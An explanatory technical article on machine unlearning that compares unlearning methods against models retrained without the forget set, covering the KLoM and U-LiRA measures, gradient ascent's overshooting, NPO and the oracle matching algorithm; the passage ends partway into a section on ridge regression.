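# Unlearning by predicting the outputs of a retrained model

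## The retrained model as the standard for unlearning, and how closeness to it is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as though certain examples had been missing from its training data. Interest in it grew out of privacy law, particularly the European Union's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Later uses include removing copyrighted text and outdated or deliberately poisoned data. Removing a record's effect from a trained model is harder than deleting the record from a database, because training spreads the effect of each example over millions or billions of numerical weights, and no one can identify which weights hold it.

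The *forget set* is the set of training examples whose effect a developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest. Discarding the model and training a new one by the same recipe on the retain set alone is certain to remove that effect. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, call a model retrained this way an *oracle*.

Retraining a large model is expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A company that retrained such a model for each deletion request would spend a similar amount every time. One way to reduce the cost is to split the training data into shards, train a model on each, and combine their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard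 held the example. But each model sees less data, which reduces accuracy unless the dataset is very large, and Hayes and colleagues add that requests scattered over most of the shards can bring the cost back to that of full retraining.

Most research therefore looks for a shortcut from the existing model to something close to an oracle. One family of methods predicts the outputs that an oracle would give, then fine-tunes the existing model (trains it a little further) until its outputs agree with the predictions. The oracle's output on an input, whether true or predicted, is called the *target* for that input. Judging these or other unlearning methods requires an exact definition of "close to an oracle".

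### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training a neural network involves several sources of randomness, including the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The target for unlearning is therefore a distribution of oracles rather than a single oracle. This distribution covers all the models that retraining might have produced, each with its probability.

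Let S be the full training set, F the forget set, R the retain set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Then A(S) is the original model and A(R) is an oracle, and both are random. Unlearning is *exact* if, for every possible forget set F, the unlearned model U(A(S), F) has the same probability distribution as A(R). The unlearned model need not equal any particular oracle.

Exactness is too much to ask of most neural networks, so Georgiev and colleagues work from a looser definition that Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. A procedure achieves *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every forget set F and every set O of possible models,

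Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ.

O can stand for any property that a model may have, such as "classifies this photograph as a dog". Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of oracles have the property. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the two inequalities require that between roughly 17% and 23% of unlearned models have it too. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning. The form comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing individuals, and it gives a similar guarantee that someone who inspects the unlearned model can infer hardly more about the forget set than they could from an oracle.

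Some procedures provably have this property for simple models, whose loss has a single minimum, and for some networks whose training is specially altered. For ordinary deep networks, researchers have to measure the property, which is difficult because its definition covers every forget set and compares distributions over a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights. Comparing the weights directly can also mislead. Hayes and colleagues note that reordering the units inside a network can produce very different weights that compute the same function, so a large distance between two sets of weights may not reflect any difference in what the models compute.

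In practice, evaluators therefore compare outputs. If unlearned models and oracles are close as distributions over weights, then their outputs, and anything else computed from the weights, are also close. The converse does not hold, so matching outputs leave open whether information survives in the weights. A later section covers that separate problem.

### What an oracle keeps from the forget set

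Under the oracle standard, a model can unlearn a document and still answer questions about it. The oracle is trained on everything except that document, and the remaining data may contain the same facts.

Georgiev, Park and colleagues, in a plain-language account of *Attribute-to-Delete*, use the Harry Potter novels as an example. Many sentences in the novels have nothing to do with wizards, and a model that was never trained on them might still complete a line about a man making telephone calls and shouting, because it was trained on similar prose. In the extreme case, a forget example has an exact copy in the retain set, and the loss on it may not change at all after retraining, as Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) observe in the conference version of their paper. Loss measures how badly the model does on an example, and training reduces it. A method that raises the loss on every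 forget example therefore moves the model away from the retrained model on examples like these.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, built a benchmark to include this overlap. They invented 120 professors, so that no language model could already have been trained on them, and wrote five documents about them in different styles: a career timeline, a feature story, an interview, a news report and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve more who appear in no other. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on all five documents and chose the career timeline as the forget set. They also trained an oracle by fine-tuning the same base model on the other four. Five sixths of the profiles in the forget document also appear in the other documents, so an unlearned model should lose only the remaining sixth and the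 document's particular wording.

Jeung and colleagues applied nine configurations of existing unlearning methods. The table shows four of them, with scores out of 100 for how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set. NPO treats the forget-set texts as answers to avoid, RMU pushes the model's internal activations on those texts in random directions, and TAU combines gradient ascent on the most strongly memorised passages with subtracting weight changes.

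| Model | Facts only in the forget document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the retained documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Oracle | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

Retraining (the oracle row) removes nearly all of the forget document's own facts and leaves the shared facts almost untouched, at 98.3 against 98.6. None of the nine configurations comes close to matching both results. RMU kept the most shared knowledge but also the most of what it should have removed. Gradient ascent removed the most but lost about half of the shared facts.

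Some of the damage comes from the protocol. Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on the retained documents' own facts fell below 70, so every method in the table had already done harm when they measured it. They intended this rule to make the methods comparable, but the scores at the stopping point range from 50.7 to 69.6 because some methods fall far below the threshold within one pass over the data. This makes the ranking of methods uncertain, but the stopping rule can't easily explain the wide gap between all of them and the oracle.

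Overlap also undermines the common practice of checking that an unlearned model treats the forget set like text it has never seen. A retrained model would fail that check on this benchmark, because most of the forget document's content also appears elsewhere in its training data. Jeung and colleagues therefore divide their privacy score by the retrained model's score. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues derive the requirement to retain shared knowledge from the definition of unlearning, because a model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one must have that knowledge too.

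### Logits and margins

For image classifiers there is a convenient single number to compare. A classifier gives each class a raw score, the *logit*, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. The *margin* says how strongly the classifier prefers the correct class to all the others together. Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, write it as

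margin = (logit of the correct class) − log(sum of e^logit over the other classes).

Suppose a model assigns three classes the logits 5, 2 and 1, and the class with logit 5 is correct. The exponentials of the other two logits sum to e² + e¹, about 10.1, and the logarithm of that sum is 2.3, so the margin is 5 − 2.3 = 2.7. The margin also equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, here about 94%. A margin of zero therefore means that p is one half.

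Margins measure closeness to the retrained model better than accuracy does. Two models can both label an image correctly, one with 55% confidence and the other with 99.9%, and that difference often results from training on the image.

### KLoM, step by step

Georgiev and colleagues introduced the *KL divergence of margins*, or KLoM, and most results on predicting an oracle's outputs rely on it. For one forget set, it is calculated as follows.

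1. Train 100 oracles on the retain set, each with fresh randomness.
2. Train 100 models on the full training set, and apply the unlearning method to each of them.
3. Pick an input, and record its margin under each of the 100 oracles and each of the 100 unlearned models.
4. Clip all margins to the range from −100 to 100, since some methods produce wild values, and sort each group of 100 into a histogram with 20 bins.
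5. Compute the KL divergence between the two histograms. If p is the share of oracles in a bin and q the share of unlearned models in it, the divergence is the sum of p · ln(p / q) over all bins.
6. Repeat for other inputs from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on.

A score of zero means the histograms agree. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile within each of the three groups of inputs as well as an average, so that large errors on a few images are not obscured by small errors on many others. The retain and validation sets matter because a method may correct the model's behaviour on the forget set while badly damaging it on other inputs. On the forget set, the score rises whether the method stops too early or overshoots the oracle's margin.

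Division by zero would occur wherever some oracles fall in a bin that no unlearned model reaches, so the calculation gives empty bins a floor of 10⁻⁵. This floor limits how high the score can go. If all oracles fall in one bin and no unlearned model does, then p is 1 there, q is 10⁻⁵, and the divergence is ln(10⁵), or about 11.5. This accounts for the paper's cap of "around 12". The cap is lower when the oracles' margins vary. If they spread evenly over five bins, the score with no overlap is 11.5 − ln 5, or about 9.9. Once the histograms no longer overlap, the score does not depend on how far apart they are, so unlearned models whose margins lie just beyond those of the oracles receive the same score as models whose margins are off by fifty.

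The KL divergence is not symmetric, and KLoM uses the direction that weights each bin by the share of *oracles* in it. If an unlearning method works perfectly in 50 runs out of 100 and does nothing in the other 50, and the oracles all sit in one bin, that bin also holds half of the unlearned models and the score is ln 2, about 0.7. If instead the oracles split evenly between two bins and every unlearned model sits in one of them, the score is about 5.1. A method can therefore have a low average score and still fail in a large fraction of its runs. A low average also does not give the guarantee of (ε, δ)-unlearning, because that guarantee limits the worst case over all properties of a model, whereas a KL divergence is an average. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a related measure, the Rényi divergence, would convert into a bound of that kind.

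Sampling noise matters when scores are low. A single oracle in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 10⁻⁵), or 0.07, to the score, so even two separate batches of oracles would rarely score exactly zero against each other. Rinberg and colleagues compared oracles with models that had not unlearned anything, varying the number of models from 2 to 100, and judged 100 to be enough for a reliable comparison.

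How much a low score means also depends on where the edges of the 20 bins lie. Twenty equal bins over the range from −100 to 100 would each be 10 units wide, and one would run from 0 to 10, which corresponds to probabilities from 50% to 99.995%. Almost every difference that matters for unlearning would fall within that bin and go undetected. If the bins instead divide only the range of the margins at a given input, they are much narrower and the measure can detect smaller differences, although one unstable model with a margin near 100 would widen them again. Georgiev and colleagues report the clipping range and the number of bins but not the edges, and Rinberg and colleagues repeat the two settings. The published plots contain many intermediate scores, which suggests narrow bins, but only weakly, because wide bins also produce intermediate scores when margins straddle an edge. Anyone who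 reuses the measure would do well to set the edges explicitly.

### U-LiRA, and the constant model that passes it

Before KLoM, the strictest test of unlearning was U-LiRA, an attack that Hayes and colleagues adapted from *membership inference*. In membership inference, an attacker who can query a model tries to guess whether a given example was in its training data. In U-LiRA, the attacker receives an unlearned model and an example, and has to decide whether the model was trained on the example and then unlearned it, or was never trained on it. If unlearning were perfect, the attacker could do no better than chance, so the ideal accuracy is 50%.

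Earlier attacks of this sort used one decision rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues argued that this made unlearning look better than it was, because some images are much harder to learn and unlearn than others. U-LiRA makes a separate rule for each example. The attacker prepares "shadow models", some of which were trained on the example and then unlearned it, while others were never trained on it. The attacker records the example's margin under each group, fits a bell curve to each set of margins, and checks which curve gives the attacked model's margin a higher likelihood.

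Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and had each network unlearn 40 different random selections of 200 images from one class. This produced 10,240 unlearned models, and the attacker practised on half of them and attacked the other half. Without unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best older attack guessed right more than 78% of the time. The older attack dropped below 55% against the two strongest methods, which suggested that they had nearly succeeded. One of these was SCRUB, a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. U-LiRA was generally more accurate than the older attack and detected more of the forgotten images' remaining influence. Some retained images also became easier to identify after unlearning.

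However, a useless model can pass U-LiRA. Georgiev and colleagues describe an unlearning method that replaces the model with one whose margin is always 7, whatever the input, so it doesn't resemble an oracle. In the practical form of the test, every model under attack has gone through unlearning, so the margin is 7 on both the unlearned examples and the examples the model was never trained on. The attacker has to give the same answer for both kinds, and each kind makes up half the examples, so its accuracy is exactly 50%, which is a passing result for the model.

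KLoM compares the same model with actual oracles. Suppose that, on some image, the oracles' margins are spread evenly over ten bins, one of which contains the value 7. The model then scores about 8, a clear failure. The bin edges also matter, because with bins ten units wide, the constant model would score a perfect zero on any image where all the oracles' margins are between 0 and 10.

This weakness appeared in practice when Georgiev and colleagues tested gradient ascent on CIFAR-10. Setting the learning rate too high brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to the ideal 50%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on validation images by about 20%. U-LiRA results should therefore be reported with the model's accuracy. U-LiRA has some advantages over KLoM, since it needs no bins and evaluates each model individually before averaging. But it assumes that margins follow a bell-shaped distribution,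 and it needs around 2,000 unlearning runs, compared with around 100 for KLoM. It also draws its forget sets at random, so it cannot test the removal of a group of similar images whose effects reinforce one another.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA conflates privacy with what they call efficacy. Privacy concerns whether an outsider can tell that an example was once in the training data. Efficacy concerns whether the unlearned model treats the example as an oracle would, which only someone with access to retrained models can check. They built a separate attack for each and aimed both at the most exposed examples, reasoning that a random sample consists mostly of safe ones. Against a method based on gradient ascent, an attack tuned to raise a false alarm in only 1% of cases caught at least 20% of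 the targeted images and up to 54% of the targeted seven-word sequences from Wikipedia text, compared with 1% for blind guessing. The constant model illustrates their distinction because it leaks nothing but has no efficacy.

### Other distances, and ready-made oracles

KLoM is one of several measures of closeness to the retrained model. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between predicted probabilities, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This divergence is symmetric and always lies between 0 and 1, so it needs no artificial cap. The benchmark then compares the unlearned model's distance from the oracle with the original model's distance, which shows how much of the gap a method has closed.

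*Designing to Forget* (2026) measures the KL divergence between the class probabilities of one unlearned model and one oracle, averaged over inputs, and proves that a small average limits how often the two models choose different classes. Let γ be the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the oracle's highest and second-highest probabilities. The share of inputs on which the models disagree is then at most (√2 / γ) times the square root of the average divergence, and their accuracies cannot differ by more than that share. The bound is loose, since a gap of 0.2 and an average divergence of 0.001 still allow disagreement on 22% of inputs. Comparing one model with one oracle also mixes the error of unlearning with the ordinary variation between training runs. KLoM uses a hundred models on each side to capture that variation.

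Training those hundred models takes a lot of computation, and each new forget set requires another hundred oracles. Rinberg and colleagues therefore trained them once and published them. For CIFAR-10, their benchmark supplies more than 100 models trained on the full data and ten forget sets, each with more than 100 oracles. For Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photographs, it supplies 100 or more full models and three forget sets with their oracles. The data card of the public collection, *KLOM-models*, lists saved weights, logits and margins, though its folder outline shows oracles for CIFAR-10 only. To test a new method, a researcher typically writes fewer than 100 lines of code, and the benchmark's software runs the unlearning and computes the scores.

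Rinberg and colleagues do not rank methods in the 2025 paper, but they mention that they might add a public leaderboard. They also propose a version of KLoM for language models, but report no measurements with it. This version would compute a margin for each successive token (a word or piece of a word) and average the divergences over the text.

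## Fine-tuning towards the oracle's outputs, and why it does not overshoot

KLoM can measure afterwards how far an unlearned model ended up from the oracles, but most unlearning methods have no comparable measure to guide them while they run. Continuing to train the original model on the retain set, the only data an oracle learned from, changes too little. By the end of its original training, the model already has a low loss on the forget set, and further training on other examples hardly alters its predictions there. When Georgiev and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, the outputs on retained and validation images stayed close to the oracles', but those on the forget set barely moved. Most methods therefore raise the loss on the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, often combined with some ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

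### Gradient ascent and the missing targets problem

Ordinary training minimises the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Since p cannot exceed 1, this loss cannot fall below zero. Gradient ascent minimises log p instead, which has no lower bound. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains, the method can always lower its objective further by pushing p closer to zero. But an oracle's p on a forgotten example is often well above zero. The model's p therefore falls past the oracle's value, because the objective has no minimum there.

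Suppose two photographs in the forget set each have a margin of 8 under the original model. Little else in the training data resembles the first, and the oracles give it a margin of 2. The retain set contains images very similar to the second, so the oracles give it a margin of 7.5. The original model therefore assigns a probability of 99.97% to both labels, while the oracles assign 88% to the first and 99.94% to the second.

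For a margin m the loss is log(1 + e^−m), and its slope has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). For simplicity, suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers the margin by this amount. At a margin of 8 the slope is only 0.0003, so the margin falls very slowly at first. Both photographs' margins reach 7.5 after about 1,170 steps, when the second is right and the first is still 5.5 too high. They reach 2 after about 2,980 steps, when the first is right and the second is 5.5 too low. At any stopping time in between, both are wrong. The first photograph's stopping time is also very hard to hit. Its margin reaches zero about eight steps after passing 2 and is near −100 a hundred steps later, because the slope approaches 1 as p approaches 0, and the margin then falls by almost 1 per step.

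A method that raises the loss on forget data has no target for how far to raise it on each example, which Georgiev and colleagues call the *missing targets problem*. The problem also affects the retain set. If the training images most similar to a retained photograph are all in the forget set, retraining without them lowers the margin on that photograph too, so a method that holds every retained output at its old value has the wrong target.

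*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that a method cannot push forget and retain examples in opposite directions if the two sets are correlated. When the forget set is chosen at random, degrading performance on it inevitably harms performance on test data. In logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, combining ascent and descent can steadily move the model further from the oracle than it was before unlearning.

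SCRUB, which did well against older privacy attacks, is a more careful version of the same idea. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) introduced it with a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. Training pushes the student's predictions away from the teacher's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set, as measured by KL divergence. The method is designed to first maximize the error on the forget set, and an optional "rewinding" step then lowers it if the application requires. Rewinding adjusts the error of the forget set as a whole, so it cannot give each example its own stopping point.

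Georgiev and colleagues followed individual CIFAR-10 images through a SCRUB run. For each image, they fitted a bell curve to the oracles' outputs, then computed how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that curve at successive points in the run. Different images came closest to the oracles at different times, and for many images in the forget set, the match then got worse as the run continued. The damage can also spread to the whole model. On one forget set of 500 images, the gradient ascent setting with the best forget-set score produced a classifier with 10.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing among the ten classes, compared with 88.5% for retraining. On the other eight forget sets, gradient ascent kept accuracy above 84%.

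Hayes and colleagues found the same differences in timing in PaLM 2, Google's language model. They fine-tuned it on random strings, invented private facts and false answers, then tried to remove one group at a time. An attacker had the most trouble recognising the random strings after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, the strings' losses were so large that they stood out, and the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. The attack's accuracy on the private facts and false answers, which were written in ordinary language, was still slowly falling.

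Hayes and colleagues then gave each random string a target, its average log probability under models that had never trained on it. They dropped a string from gradient ascent once its log probability fell below that target, but many strings kept becoming less probable afterwards. The researchers think the model was learning to assign a large loss to any random string, so ascent on the remaining strings also affected the dropped ones. When the run ended, the attacker was still right more than 75% of the time. Stopping ascent on each example at its target is therefore not enough, because training on one example changes the probabilities of others. The objective must also be able to raise an example's probability again if it falls too low.

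### Where the probability goes in a language model

A language model assigns each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities must sum to one. If training lowers the probability of one token, the probability of others must rise, and gradient ascent does not specify which.

Suppose a model is trained to forget a sentence, and it initially gives the sentence's next token a probability of 90% and three alternatives 6%, 3% and 1%. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) analyzes the case where gradient ascent lowers only the first token's logit and leaves the differences between the other logits unchanged. As the first token's probability falls towards zero, the alternatives keep their proportions and approach 60%, 30% and 10%. The most likely alternative is often a synonym, in which case the model stops producing the original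 word but still conveys its meaning.

This is a simplification, because the gradient also moves the other logits, each in proportion to its token's current probability. Suppose ascent continues after the forgotten token's probability has fallen to 1%, with the alternatives at 59.4%, 29.7% and 9.9%. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes the alternatives to 67.7%, 25.2% and 6.9%. The leading token gains probability and all the others lose it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the "squeezing effect" and shows that it grows stronger as the suppressed token becomes less likely, as happens when a method overshoots its target. If the same few tokens lead at every position, the model will repeat itself.

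Observations of real models only partly fit this account. According to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), gradient ascent first shifts probability to likely paraphrases of the forgotten answer, as the calculation suggests, but later their probability collapses too. *ReLearn* (2025) reports that after gradient ascent on Llama 2, the five most probable tokens were more or less random. The objective doesn't specify where the probability should go, and a calculation on the logits of one position can't predict where it ends up, because training changes weights that all tokens share.

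Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured how often this ends in gibberish. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors, then used several methods to unlearn 400 of the pairs. The overlap columns show how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

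| Model | Gibberish answers to forget-set questions | Overlap, forget set | Overlap, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 90.8 | 90.1 |
| Retrained | 0% | 38.1 | 91.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| SCRUB | 45% | 26.8 | 30.2 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 24% | 28.6 | 31.8 |
| Ascent plus training on the retain set | 0% | 41.9 | 60.1 |

The retrained model gives fluent wrong answers. When asked which of an invented author's books most clearly reflects his father's profession, it made up a plausible title. The collapsed model repeated the word "keen". Lu and colleagues scored both replies by their log likelihood, the quantity that gradient ascent minimises, and got about −1.0 for the made-up title and −1.5 for the repetition, so by this measure the gibberish is the better result. The last row of the table shows that ordinary training on the retain set can prevent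 gibberish, but the model trained this way still lost a third of its overlap on questions it should have answered as before. Lu and colleagues also plotted the retrained model's log likelihood for each forgotten answer and found a wide spread of values, so text has the missing targets problem just as photographs do.

Unlearning causes similar damage in code generation. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods for removing copyrighted code. The methods suppressed about 90% of it, but the models' general coding ability fell by more than 60%. Some models refused to write code, some produced broken syntax, and some fell back on very common tokens such as line breaks.

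### Bounded objectives, from 2024 onwards

*Negative Preference Optimization* (April 2024) reported that gradient ascent alone quickly reduced a language model's usefulness to zero, and that the quality of forgetting improved only briefly before it fell too. The paper named this "catastrophic collapse" and traced it to the constant speed at which the objective can push a model's outputs away. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) had recommended gradient ascent because it needs no examples of good answers, and had predicted that large models would tolerate an operation that would wreck a small classifier.

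Its remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), replaces log p with a loss that has a lower bound. If r is the ratio of the current probability of a forgotten answer to its original probability, the NPO loss is proportional to log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant that the developer sets. With β = 1, the push on log p has the relative size r/(1 + r), which starts at one half and falls to about one hundredth when the probability is a hundredth of its original value. The model therefore moves away more and more slowly. But the loss is lowest at r = 0, whatever the oracle's probability is, so NPO slows the overshooting without giving the model a probability at which to stop. The 2024 paper describes NPO as diverging more slowly than gradient ascent, and the 24% in the table came from a model unlearned with NPO.

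Later methods added other restraints. For example, *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines gradient ascent on the forgotten answer with a loss on safe answers, which partly redirects the model towards them.

By 2026 many methods were so restrained that they stopped short of the retrained model. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 of them, including NPO, on Llama 3 models of three sizes, again using TOFU. They defined the margin as the log probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, measured at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the average margin on the forget set remained above that of a model trained without it. The one exception had lost its general abilities. The average can hide individual examples that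 overshot. NPO stays above the retrained model here but falls below it in the Lu table, though the two studies use different models, settings and measures. In both studies, where a method without targets ends up depends on its settings.

### The oracle matching algorithm

Georgiev and colleagues reverse the objective, so that training moves the model towards a fixed set of outputs. They first suppose that someone could look up an oracle's outputs but not its weights. *Oracle matching* fine-tunes the original model to reproduce these outputs on a sample of inputs. It takes the original model, the oracle's logits for the sampled inputs, a sample size r and a number of passes T, and runs as follows.

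1. Start from the weights of the original model.
2. Draw r examples at random from the retain set.
3. Add the whole forget set to them.
4. Go through the combined set in small batches. For each input, compute the model's logits, subtract the oracle's, square the differences and add them up.
5. After each batch, change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces this sum.
6. When the pass is complete, draw a new sample from the retain set and repeat, until there have been T passes.

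This procedure does not use the correct labels. It also treats forget and retain examples the same way, so it does not assume which losses should rise. If the oracle is still confident about a forgotten image, the fine-tuned model should be too.

Let f be the vector of the model's logits on some input and f* the oracle's. The loss is ‖f − f*‖², and its gradient with respect to f is 2(f − f*). The gradient is zero when f equals f*, and if a logit goes past its target, its gradient changes sign and training moves it back. Suppose that training acts directly on the margins of the two photographs from before, with a step size of 0.1. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the target. After ten steps, the first photograph's margin, which started 6 away from its target, is 0.64 away, and the second's, which started 0.5 away, is 0.05 away. After twenty steps, the distances are 0.07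 and 0.006. The margins still approach their targets at different speeds, but both will be close if training stops at any later step.

Fine-tuning avoids overshooting only if the step size is small enough. In the same example, a step larger than 1 would move the margin further past its target each time. All the examples also share one set of weights, so a network might settle where the gradients from different examples cancel and none of them is exactly at its target. The calculation guarantees only that if the model matches the oracle on every sampled input, no example pushes it away.

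The same reasoning applies to a language model's next-token predictions. Let q be the oracle's probabilities over the vocabulary and p the model's. The KL divergence between them, weighted by the oracle's probabilities as in KLoM, has the derivative p_i − q_i with respect to the logit of token i. Suppose the model assigns 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% to four tokens, and the oracle assigns them 20%, 50%, 20% and 10%. The derivatives are then 0.70, −0.44, −0.17 and −0.09. A training step lowers the first logit and raises the other three, and all four derivatives are zero when the distributions match. Unlike gradient ascent, this loss specifies how much probability each token should have. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes oracle matching of language models with this loss.

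For classifiers judged by KLoM, which compares margins, squared distance between logits is a more sensitive loss than KL divergence. The second photograph's margins of 8 and 7.5 correspond to probabilities that differ by only 0.0002, so the KL gradient on it is almost zero, while the squared difference in margins still gives a clear signal.

A fixed reference value prevents overshoot only if the loss penalises errors on both sides of it. Yin and colleagues propose a correction that uses the retrained model's own margins, but their penalty only lowers margins that are above the reference and never raises those below it. They chose this design to make the forgotten material hard to restore by further training. On the smallest Llama 3 model, the average margin ended about 31 below the retrained model's. That may serve their purpose, but it is a very large overshoot if the goal is to approximate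 retraining.

Fine-tuning can be stable even when the target is wrong, so the quality of the unlearning still depends entirely on the target. For code models, Jiang and colleagues build a target from the original model's predictions by removing the probability of the code to be forgotten and keeping the pattern among the remaining tokens. Their models kept far more of their coding ability than those trained with earlier methods, but the target is a guess at what a model without the data would write. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, observe that fine-tuning towards a fixed teacher needs no stopping rule, whereas methods that push losses up and down do.

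### Tests with true oracle outputs

To test the fine-tuning step separately, Georgiev and colleagues trained real oracles and used their outputs. They worked with two kinds of image classifier, the small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-18 on Living-17.

The CIFAR-10 experiments use nine forget sets. Three are random, with 10, 100 and 500 images according to the detailed list, although the accompanying text gives 1,000 for the largest. The other six are groups of related images, such as dogs that all face the same way. To find these groups, the researchers estimated how much each of the 50,000 training images affects the prediction on each other one, then extracted the two strongest patterns of variation (the first two principal components) from the resulting table. Each pattern gave three forget sets: the 10 images that express it most strongly, the top 100, and the 250 highest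 together with the 250 lowest. Living-17 has three forget sets, one with 500 random images and two with 200 images of one subtype within a broader class. The related groups are a harder test because removing random images usually leaves plenty of similar ones in the training data, while removing a whole cluster can change how the model treats everything like it.

The researchers compared oracle matching with gradient ascent, further training on the retain set, SCRUB, partial retraining (training a new network on the retain set for only part of the usual time) and doing nothing. The comparison favoured the existing unlearning methods in one respect, because the researchers tuned those methods separately for each forget set. For oracle matching, they chose the settings once and then varied only the size of the retain sample and the number of passes.

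Oracle matching came close to the oracles on forget, retain and validation images, using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. The existing unlearning methods did clearly worse, and were often worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

A rough count makes the 5% figure plausible. Training ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 takes 24 passes over 50,000 images, or 1.2 million image presentations. Eight passes of oracle matching over 100 forget images and 2,000 retained ones take 16,800, which is 1.4% of that. Neither percentage includes the compute needed to produce the targets, which in this experiment came from fully retrained models. The result therefore shows only that the fine-tuning would take little compute if the targets were already available.

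The fewer retained images the method needs, the more it saves. Sampling about 4% of the retain set was enough for the model to agree with the oracles on most of the unsampled retained images. A higher share of forget images in the mixture gave better results on the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that, for the forget sets they studied, a network that behaves like an oracle exists close to the original in weight space, and that a modest number of oracle outputs is enough to find it.

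The researchers also repeated the image-by-image tracking that had exposed SCRUB's overshooting. Under oracle matching, the images still approached the oracles at different speeds, but once they got there, they rarely became noticeably worse. Oracle matching was also less sensitive to the learning rate. For one group of 100 related images, the researchers called a learning rate reasonable if it kept the 85th percentile of KLoM below 6 for forget, retain and validation images. The reasonable rates spanned less than a factor of ten for SCRUB and a much wider range for oracle matching. The threshold of 6 is generous on a scale that ends near 12, and the researchers admit that they picked it arbitrarily. They used the 85th percentile because SCRUB never scored well at higher percentiles.

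### Drift on the retain set

A model that matches the oracles on the sampled inputs may not match them elsewhere. After oracle matching, models still differed from the oracles on the worst few per cent of retained and validation images, and the gap was widest on the retain set. This is a drawback because unlearning is supposed to leave the retain set undisturbed.

Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the overfitting from the original training. Both the original model and the oracle have trained on the retained images, so both are more confident about them than they would be about new ones. Oracle matching preserves this extra confidence only on the images in its sample, and changes to the shared weights can reduce it on the other retained images. The smaller gap on validation images is indirect evidence for this explanation, since no model had extra confidence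 about those. A direct test would fix the sample for a whole run and compare the retained images inside it with those outside. If the explanation is right, margins should fall below the oracles' only outside the sample. A larger sample should reduce the drift but would require more targets.

Poorly chosen targets can also cause problems. If a hundred models were all fine-tuned towards the same oracle, their margins would cluster around its values and lack the spread that KLoM tests for, so each model needs targets that vary as the oracles do. Inaccurate targets are more serious. If the first photograph's target is 5 when the oracles' margin is 2, training will bring the model to 5 and hold it there as firmly as it would have at 2, and further fine-tuning will not correct the error.

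## What can be proved in linear regression

No one has proved that oracle matching works on neural networks, but in linear regression a short calculation gives the model's distance from the oracle after any number of steps. Georgiev and colleagues chose a form of regression in which the missing targets problem does not arise. In this setting, plain gradient descent on the retain set also reaches the oracle, so the two methods differ only in how quickly they reach it.

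### Ridge regression with more dimensions than examples

A linear model takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Its prediction is xᵀθ, where θ is the list of weights. Ridge regression picks the θ that minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + λ‖θ‖².

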